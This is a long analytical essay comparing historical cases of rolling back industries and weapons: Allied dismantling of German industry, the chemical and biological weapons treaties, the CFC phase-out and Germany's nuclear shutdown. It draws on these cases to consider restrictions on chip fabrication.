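The American and British occupiers had to feed West Germany. *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-1952* (Berger and Ritschl, 1995) puts their aid at $537 million in 1945–46, $600 million in 1947 and just over $1 billion in 1948. Britain paid the larger share in 1947, $363 million, while rationing bread at home. The dismantled factories brought in very little by comparison. According to *Whacking Up Germany's Factories*, a report in *Papers Past*, the American zone had delivered equipment from 183 plants since the end of the war, worth nearly £12.5 million, or about $50 million at the July 1949 exchange rate. The United States spent about eighteen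 times as much on aid to West Germany in 1949 alone. A machine tool loses much of its value when it is removed and shipped to a country that lacks the rest of the production line.

The revised plan of 1947 explains why the British and American zones would struggle to pay for their imports if the Allies cut German heavy industry. The zones needed at least $2 billion of imports a year, about half of it food, seed and fertiliser. Before the war they had exported about $1.75 billion worth of goods a year at 1947 prices, but two-thirds of that was metals, machinery and chemicals, which came from the industries the Allies wanted to cut. To earn the extra money from unrestricted goods alone, such as textiles and ceramics, the zones would have had to raise exports of those goods by about 90%, which the planners called "obviously impracticable". Herbert Hoover, the former American president, reported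 in 1947 after a visit to Germany that the country could become pastoral only if 25 million people were exterminated or moved.

Germany's neighbours also needed its machinery. German firms had supplied much of Europe's before the war, and without them the neighbours had to buy from the United States with dollars they didn't have. Berger and Ritschl argue that the Marshall Plan was chiefly a way to restore West Germany as Western Europe's supplier of capital goods, so that American aid could eventually end. France resisted strongly because it had hoped to take over Germany's position. According to a telegram in the State Department records, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, told his British and American colleagues in November 1949 that France now cared less about reparations than about security, and questioned whether Germany should keep more steel capacity.

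The dates suggest that cost drove the change of policy before rivalry with the Soviet Union did, although most popular accounts give the rivalry as the main reason. Clay stopped the deliveries ten months before President Truman announced the policy of containing Soviet power, and Vonyó points out that American practice in Germany was at odds with a harsh peace well before the Marshall Plan. In May 1946 Clay was worried about both the German economy and the quarrels among the occupiers. The two were hard to separate, because American taxpayers had to make up the difference when Soviet food did not arrive in the west in exchange for western machinery. The rivalry certainly sped up the change, since a hungry and idle West Germany looked easy for communists to win over.

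The western Allies dropped their plan to dismantle German industry within about three and a half years, even though the factories belonged to an enemy. A group of governments that closed chip fabs would be in a similar position, except that many would be closing their own.

### What happened to output

West German industry had considerably more plant and equipment in 1948 than before the war, despite wartime destruction and dismantling. Vonyó, drawing on several decades of research, reports that its capital stock grew by 75% between 1936 and 1943, as the Nazi government prepared for war and fought it. Bombing and ground fighting destroyed about 17% of industrial capital but seriously damaged only 6.5% of the machinery. Dismantling and the return of looted property took about 4%. Contemporaries believed that war and dismantling had crippled the industry. Early postwar estimates, which later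 work overturned, put its capital stock in 1947 at less than two-thirds of the level of the late 1930s.

The threat of dismantling did nearly as much damage as the dismantling itself. Owners who expected to lose a factory stopped investing in it and put off repairs. By one estimate, this "fear factor" cut the capital stock by almost 3% between April 1945 and June 1948. Chipmakers would probably react the same way to a credible threat of closure, so a rollback could start to reduce capacity before any fab was shut. If the threat was later withdrawn, though, investment could return just as fast.

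There is little evidence for the common claim that dismantling helped Germany by forcing firms to replace old machines with new ones. West German equipment was fairly modern in 1948, but mostly because firms had bought so much of it during the arms boom. Fear of dismantling made machinery older and worse maintained on average, and the plan's preference for leaving the older steelworks in place would have had the same effect. The claim probably arose because some firms that lost nearly everything did rebuild with new plant in the 1950s.

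Economic historians still disagree about the timing of the recovery. Werner Abelshauser argued that it was well under way before the currency reform of June 1948, and that official figures missed some of the growth because firms under-reported their output. Berger and Ritschl find a jump in output at the time of the reform that they do not think under-reporting can explain. None of them attributes the slow start to a shortage of machines. Broken railways, price controls and the lack of a usable currency mattered more. The original steel cap had little chance to limit production, because coal and transport shortages held West German steel output to about 3 million tons in 1947. By 1955 output was above 21 million tons, more than the whole of Germany had made in 1936.

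The Soviet zone shows what a more determined occupier could do. By one estimate, the Soviet Union and Poland took 30% of the zone's surviving industrial capital. Other estimates are lower, but East Germany's industrial capital fell from more than 140% of its 1936 level in 1944 to about 80% in 1948. The Soviet government could keep dismantling factories for so long because it was willing to let East Germans bear the hardship. Even so, East Germany became one of the most industrialised countries in the Soviet bloc.

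### The people who knew how

The western Allies mostly left the workforce alone. Many firms used wartime profits to keep skilled workers on the payroll while the factories were nearly idle, and refugees from the east added millions of people of working age. American and British investigators copied patents, drawings and research reports on an enormous scale, but the people who had written them still had the knowledge.

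The optics firm Carl Zeiss lost both its equipment and some of its staff. In June 1945, just before Soviet troops took over its home town of Jena, American forces moved about 80 of its managers and scientists west. The Soviet authorities then stripped most of the Jena works and sent several hundred specialists to the Soviet Union. Within little more than a year, the group in the west had set up a new company at Oberkochen, where Zeiss now builds optics for ASML. Jena recovered as well. Fewer than a hundred people from a much larger company were enough to start again, although they had customers, a friendly occupying power and no ban on their trade.

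Aircraft makers had none of these advantages. The Allies dismantled their factories almost completely and banned production for a decade, while the United States, the Soviet Union and others hired or carried off many of the best engineers. West German firms missed the first ten years of the jet age and returned to the business in the second half of the 1950s, largely by building foreign designs under licence. Of the German cases, this comes closest to the deepest form of rollback, which removes both equipment and teams. The losses set the industry back badly but did not end it, and foreign companies were available to teach German firms what they had missed.

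### The bans that lasted longer

Petersberg left many restrictions in place. It kept a limit of 11.1 million tons on West German steel output and still provided for the removal of research equipment with security uses at two chemical plants. The western governments disagreed about what to do with steelmaking capacity above the limit. A State Department telegram of September 1949 suggested keeping it idle until the Allies could review Germany's conduct. Most of the other governments had wanted to remove it. In a January 1949 memorandum in the State Department files, an American official noted that they favoured dismantling mainly to ensure that nobody could break the production limits. An idle steelworks can restart in weeks or months, and an idle fab probably could too if its owner had maintained it.

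Because of the Korean War, the western powers needed steel for their own rearmament from 1950, and in 1951 they agreed to let West Germany exceed its steel cap for that purpose. The same agreement lifted the bans on synthetic oil and rubber but kept the limits on capacity. It also kept controls on precision ball bearings and on electronic valves, the glass tubes that electronics used before transistors became common. West Germany could make some types of valve only up to 50 watts and 250 megahertz, an early case of governments restricting electronics by performance. Most of the remaining industrial controls ended with the occupation in 1955.

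The ban on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons outlasted the other restrictions. In 1954, as part of the agreements that brought it into NATO, West Germany promised not to make these weapons on its territory and accepted inspection of the relevant factories. It repeated the promise in 1990 as a condition of reunification. Limits on large warships, bombers and long-range missiles from the same agreements were lifted one by one, the last in the 1980s. The weapons ban cost little to keep because the weapons had no civilian market, and West Germany gained an alliance and its sovereignty in return. A cap on steel production, by contrast, cost West Germany and its trading partners more with each year of economic growth.

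## Banning chemical weapons with inspectors and biological weapons without them

West Germany gave up chemical and biological weapons as one condition of joining an alliance. Two later treaties were meant to make every country do the same, including the superpowers, which had the largest programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Nearly every state has joined both. Only the chemical treaty provided for inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of what inspection adds when sovereign states give up something they already know how to make.

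### Declaring, sealing and destroying

The chemical treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague with about 500 staff and 193 member states. A government that joins has 30 days to declare what it has. According to the OPCW (2025), the declaration must give the location, quantity and detailed inventory of its weapons, include a general plan for destroying them, and list any transfers since 1946. The government must also declare every plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946.

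Inspectors then visit the sites and check the inventory against the declaration. The owner has to stop production at once and close its weapons plants within 90 days. Inspectors put seals on the plants and stores, which would reveal a break-in to the next team but not prevent one.

A country with chemical weapons chooses how to destroy them and pays for it, but the method must be irreversible and inspectors must be able to watch. The country must also demolish its weapons plants or, with the other members' permission, convert them to civilian use. Russia in particular wanted conversion, because some of its weapons lines stood inside large civilian chemical works. A converted plant loses its specialised equipment and must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other chemical factory. Inspectors can keep returning for at least ten years. Libya joined the treaty in 2004 with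 three plants, destroyed one and converted two, and inspectors were still visiting the converted plants in November 2024.

By August 2025, 14 states had declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. They had destroyed 74 of the plants and converted the other 23. The occupiers of Germany never finished dealing with the plants on their own list, even though they had troops at the factory gates. The chemical weapons plants were easier to give up because hardly anyone earned a living from them.

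### Twenty-six years and about $40 billion

Destroying the weapons themselves took much longer. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it held by the United States and Russia. *Destruction*, a summary by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), reports 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants, totaling 236,150 inspector-days. Inspections averaged 115 inspector-days each because teams stayed on site while the work went on.

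The treaty's *Order of destruction* section set a ten-year limit for destroying the most dangerous weapons, and another provision allowed up to five more years. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that this extended deadline would run out in 2012 and that there was no legal basis for moving it again. After "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates", the members let the main possessors continue destroying their weapons past the deadline in return for more openness about their progress. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained anywhere, 26 years after the work began.

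Arias (2024), then head of the agency, acknowledged in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* that destroying the agents proved harder and more expensive than making them. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to spend less than $2 billion and finish by 1994. It eventually spent about $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per tonne. Congress had forbidden the Army to move chemical munitions across state lines, so the Army had to build a destruction plant at every depot. Russia needed foreign help, including about $1 billion from the United States for a single plant.

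The members were probably right not to treat the missed deadline as a breach, since both countries were clearly getting rid of the weapons and inspectors could measure how much was left. Chipmaking equipment poses no comparable hazard, and destroying it would cost far less than doing without it.

### Inspecting an industry that keeps working

Ordinary chemical companies handle many of the substances that a weapons programme would need, so the treaty also covers these companies. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but no large-scale market. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities.

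Governments collect figures from industry and send them to The Hague every year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* describes declarations that cover companies, universities and public bodies and include forecasts for the following year. Britain must also report large-scale production of discrete organic chemicals, a broad class that includes many everyday products.

Inspectors then visit a sample of the plants. In a 2015 announcement carried by Diplomat Magazine, the OPCW put the number of inspections at 241 a year, in a system covering more than 80 countries. Close to 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, so a typical plant would be inspected about once every twenty years, although inspectors visit plants with riskier chemicals more often. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections, compared with 3,518 at weapons sites.

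Chemical companies mostly supported the treaty and its inspections. The main American trade association helped negotiators design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Its companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, but they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, because countries in the treaty may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it.

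Challenge inspections are for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member state at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, and the search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. The accused government may cover up equipment unrelated to the accusation, and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site.

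By October 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that demands one has to reveal some of its intelligence and risks a retaliatory demand. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say they cleared it. A power that nobody has used in 28 years may still deter some cheating, but its value is hard to judge.

### What Syria kept back

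Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people and led the United States to threaten air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared.

The list was false. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check it. The team held 27 rounds of talks with Assad's officials, who amended the list 20 times. Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators identified 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use in Syria: 14 with chlorine, three with sulphur mustard and three with sarin. The OPCW and a joint mission with the UN have blamed government forces for ten attacks and the Islamic State group for three. The government's attacks included the use of sarin at Lataminah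 and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, more than a year after its declared weapons were gone.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Syria had originally reported having chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). In March 2026 the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) said that the programme might have involved more than 100 locations. It also said that 19 of the 26 discrepancies identified since 2014 were still unresolved. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

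In June Syria declared another production plant, not included in the earlier total of 97, along with two stores and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. They were the first Syrian chemical munitions it had seen destroyed since 2014.

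Even a cooperative government can lose track of undeclared items. Inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the country would ever have a completely accurate declaration.

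The inspectors suspected within months that Assad's declaration was incomplete, and they refused to certify it for a decade. But they could not search the country without the government's help, and member states could not agree to force it to cooperate. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in 2017, and the members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

The agency's position is even weaker in Sudan. The United States has accused the Sudanese army of using chlorine in the civil war that began in 2023. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that the agency had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on its own initiative. That leaves the decision to the council, where Sudan has a seat. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026)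 reports that members have chosen other African states for the term that begins in May 2027.

### Nerve agents in small quantities

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok. Soviet chemists had secretly developed this family of nerve agents while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and Russia had never declared it. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died of the same poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. Another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that somebody had poisoned him again, with a different toxin, before he died in prison in 2024.

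Negotiators designed the treaty's declarations and inspections for military quantities. A stockpile of thousands of tonnes needs factories, depots and transport, which inspectors can look for. An assassin needs so little of a chemical agent that one laboratory could supply it, and inspectors who visit each civilian plant about every twenty years will not find that laboratory. Leading-edge chips would not pose this problem, since nobody can make useful numbers of them on a laboratory bench.

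The treaty did not try to remove knowledge of how to make chemical weapons either. Each member may hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine, research and protection against attack, so chemists in some countries still work with them legally. Arias has warned that new and more toxic chemicals can now be made "faster, cheaper, and more covertly". If he is right, inspectors would have to watch a growing number of places.

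### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons before a treaty banned them. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, after advisers concluded that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. The Army destroyed its stocks. Its production plant in Arkansas became a toxicology research centre, and part of its research base at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, switched to cancer research.

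Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. They agreed fairly quickly because they left out verification, which the Soviet Union resisted and many western officials thought impractical. The treaty has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 members have been supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the ones that arrive.

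Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. Experience in Iraq gave some support to the first argument. UN inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War had far wider powers than any treaty was likely to grant, and they still took four years to get the government to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

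### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain, but it enlarged its own biological weapons programme after signing. In 1973–74 its leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology business. Biopreparat and older military laboratories together ran dozens of sites. Estimates of the programme's workforce in the late 1980s go as high as 60,000, about half of them in Biopreparat.

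Western governments got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several respected western scientists found that plausible. Western governments had no right to inspect the plant, so they could not settle the argument.

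Proof came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a much larger organisation than western intelligence had imagined. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where they met evasive answers and locked doors. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the same year and later published a detailed account.

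The expanded programme therefore stayed hidden from western governments for most of the 17 years between the signing and Pasechnik's defection, and from the public for about 20 years. It is still unclear whether it fully ended. A plan for mutual visits agreed in 1992 broke down within a few years, Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to outsiders, and the US State Department still believes Russia has an offensive programme.

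Alibek and others later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact closed its offensive programme, but it had no trusted way to prove it. Without inspectors, the treaty had no means of catching Soviet cheating or of reassuring Soviet officials that the United States was complying.

### Why large programmes still struggled

The Soviet programme achieved less than its budget would suggest. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) uses interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to explain why. She argues that success depended on tacit knowledge, which stayed with particular teams, and on managers who kept those teams together and let them talk to each other. This challenges the common belief that anyone with the right materials and published papers can make a biological weapon.

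One of her main examples is Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan. Its staff received the documents for a weapon the Soviet military had already produced. They still needed several years and specialists from the original sites to make the process work in a new building. Nuclear weapons makers have had similar trouble repeating their own earlier work.

Secrecy made the work harder. To hide a programme, its managers spread it across sites, give each group only part of the information and forbid scientists to consult colleagues elsewhere. This blocks the exchanges through which skills spread. Smaller programmes did even worse. Iraq's produced crude weapons after years of work. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but all its attempts at biological attack failed.

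If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the biological ban had some effect even without inspectors, because it forced anyone who broke it to work in secret. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists slowed or limited biological weapons programmes among its many examples of technological restraint. It also lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which did not happen, so each example needs checking. The biological one seems sound, although the Soviet case suggests that secrecy makes a rich state's programme more expensive without stopping it.

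The end of the Soviet programme left thousands of skilled people with little or no pay. From 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia funded a centre in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists civilian research grants, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad. The United States also paid to dismantle Stepnogorsk. These programmes kept many scientists in legitimate work but also preserved much of their expertise.

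### What inspection added, and what made it easy to accept

No chemical programme on the scale of Biopreparat has come to light in any member state since 1997. Inspection is partly responsible, because a government would find it very hard to run dozens of weapons plants while inspectors visit its chemical industry and rival states study its declarations. Inspection also let the United States and Russia watch each other disarm, and neither would have disarmed on trust. It did much less to uncover what governments chose to hide. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the Novichok programme, just as Pasechnik revealed Biopreparat, and the Syrian caches turned up after a revolution.

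The comparison slightly overstates what inspection achieved, because the Cold War had ended by the time the inspectors started work, and the largest owners no longer much wanted their chemical weapons. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Wind could blow it back over the side that released it, and troops with masks and suits could fight on through it. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production. The treaty confirmed a decision that its two most important members had largely made already. By contrast, owners of AI chips are buying as many as the fabs can make.

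Military value also depends on the enemy. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth a vast secret effort while Nixon's advisers thought them superfluous. In the 1980s, Iraq used gas extensively against Iranian soldiers, many of them poorly protected, and against unprotected Kurdish villagers. Assad's forces used it on towns they were struggling to capture. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the chemical treaty in September 2025, and three of those four have spent decades preparing for war with a neighbour.

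## Phasing out CFCs and closing nuclear power stations

Hardly anyone earned a living from chemical weapons, but many people did from nuclear power stations and from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in most refrigerators and aerosol cans of the early 1970s. Governments passed laws to end both anyway. Nearly every country has stopped making CFCs, and no government wants to bring them back. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and Taiwan its last in 2025, but Taiwan is already preparing to restart a plant.

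### How the Montreal Protocol worked

American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as refrigerants that would not burn or poison people. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosols, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards. By the late 1980s companies were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

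The treaty's first version only required industrial countries to hold their production and consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then halve them by 1998. But members met regularly to review the science, and they soon tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, with small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The treaty defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could watch a limited number of chemical plants and ports instead of millions of refrigerators.

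Companies could have escaped these limits by moving production to a country outside the treaty. To prevent that, members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped selling CFCs to non-members and banned imports of refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from those countries. South Korea had been building up its own CFC industry but joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the schedule, also to protect its exports.

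Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards. They dropped the idea in 1993 because customs officers could not have identified such goods. A similar ban on chips would be easier to apply, since analysts can cut a chip open and identify the process that made it.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and objected to paying for a problem that richer ones had caused. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund, and they have since contributed more than $4 billion to it. The fund covers the extra cost of converting factories to other chemicals. It also paid Chinese producers about $150 million and Indian producers about $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages.

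The largest producer, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed limits on them for years. It began to support an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The main replacements, HCFCs and HFCs, were close chemical relatives that DuPont and its big rivals were well placed to make. These replacements sold for higher prices, and a worldwide ban meant customers would have to buy them.

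But many of these replacements were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The deadlines therefore did much to create the substitutes needed to meet them. Of the substitutes, HCFCs also damage ozone, though less than CFCs, and HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Members later added both to the treaty.

Compliance was good but imperfect. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States in the mid-1990s, when older car air conditioners still needed them. Russia kept producing after the 1996 deadline until foreign donors paid it to close its plants in 2000.

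### The illegal revival of CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own CFC production to a UN secretariat, with no equivalent of the chemical weapons inspectors to verify it. According to those reports, production had ended worldwide by the start of 2010. Scientists provide an independent check by measuring CFCs in the air at 13 remote sites. They work in two networks, one run by the US government's atmospheric agency (NOAA) and the other by an international group of universities and institutes.

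One of the gases they measure is CFC-11, which companies used mostly to make insulating foam. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions could not stop at once, but they should have kept falling. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen. The amount in the atmosphere fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast.

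Two other measurements pointed to a new source in the northern hemisphere. Air mixes slowly across the equator, and the difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases, which it had not done before 2013.

In a simple model of the atmosphere, CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about a quarter. More detailed models, which allow for changes in the winds, suggested that the true increase might be as little as half that, but they still showed an increase. Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the extra CFC-11 was escaping from old insulated buildings as they were demolished, but that should have shown up first in rich countries, where emissions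 seemed to be falling. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to industrial areas to detect individual plumes of polluted air. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains, they then ran computer models with weather data to work out where the plumes had come from. Eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have no station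 near enough.

Air samples could not show which companies were responsible. Reporters from the New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Officials closed some illegal plants.

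Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (2014–2018 for the world, 2014–2017 for China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but much of the ± 10 comes from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. That uncertainty affects every year in much the same way, so scientists know the changes in emissions more precisely than the totals. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the decline since 2014–2017.

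The illegal plants made much more CFC-11 than was emitted, because most of it stayed in the foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Reported production in developing countries had peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, so illegal production was probably at least half as large as legal production there had been at its peak. Chinese inspections found only a small part of the production that the measurements implied. The new foam contains 90,000–725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out for decades, although the harm to the ozone layer should be small if production has stopped.

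CIRES, a research institute in Colorado that took part in the work, calls this the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. Stephen Montzka, who led the 2018 study, thought the treaty had faced a major test and "appears to have passed". That seems fair, though Chinese enforcement may not have started as a response to foreign scientists. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that CFC production in eastern China declined during 2017–2018, so the decline may have begun before the first paper came out in May 2018. Chinese enforcement was probably responsible for the decline either way.

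The cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it, even though CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect because it has no natural source and lasts in the air for about half a century. Chip fabs also release long-lived fluorinated gases, and scientists have used measurements from Gosan to estimate East Asian emissions of two of them. But display factories and aluminium smelters emit some of the same gases, and fabs can destroy most of theirs before release, so air samples alone would not reveal a hidden chip line.

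### Germany's seventeen reactors

In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens signed an agreement with Germany's nuclear operators to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation. His conservative successor, Angela Merkel, extended the reactors' lives in 2010 by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and Merkel changed her mind within days. Germany's 17 reactors had supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and that summer parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022.

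Eight German reactors closed for good in 2011 (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Three more closed between 2015 and 2019, and another three at the end of 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led to a gas shortage, so the government let the last three run until April 2023. Together, those three produced about 32 terawatt-hours a year, around 6% of the country's electricity.

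The operators sued. Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out in 2016 but ruled that the operators deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government settled for €2.4 billion. The cost to everyone else was much larger. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 draft put it at about $12 billion, so the estimate depends a good deal on its assumptions.

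As defenders of the phase-out point out, Germany's wind and solar output grew by more than its nuclear output fell, and in 2023 the country burned less coal than it had for decades. But Germany subsidised wind and solar anyway, and it could have burned less coal sooner if it had kept the reactors running. The estimate leaves out the reassurance that many Germans felt when the reactors closed, which is hard to give a monetary value. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have had to severely overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the benefits outweighed the costs.

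Germany also lost much of the industry behind the reactors. Siemens, which had built most of them, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the nuclear business. Operators retired staff or moved them to dismantling work, and demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and at Gundremmingen in 2025.

How much remains is now a political question. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, that engineers could still restart the most recently closed reactors. They said that people with the right experience still exist, because plants of German or similar design are operating or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. They also asked the government to preserve know-how in colleges and among manufacturers, which suggests they expect it to fade.

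The consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia claim in a report that up to 14 reactors could run again if dismantling stopped in January 2027. Both organisations want that outcome, and 14 seems optimistic given that eight of the 17 reactors had been shut for 15 years. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site news.de, argues that a restart would cost more than it brought in. The harder problem is that nobody seems willing to run the plants. According to the former managers' letter, the operators have no interest in resuming under current rules.

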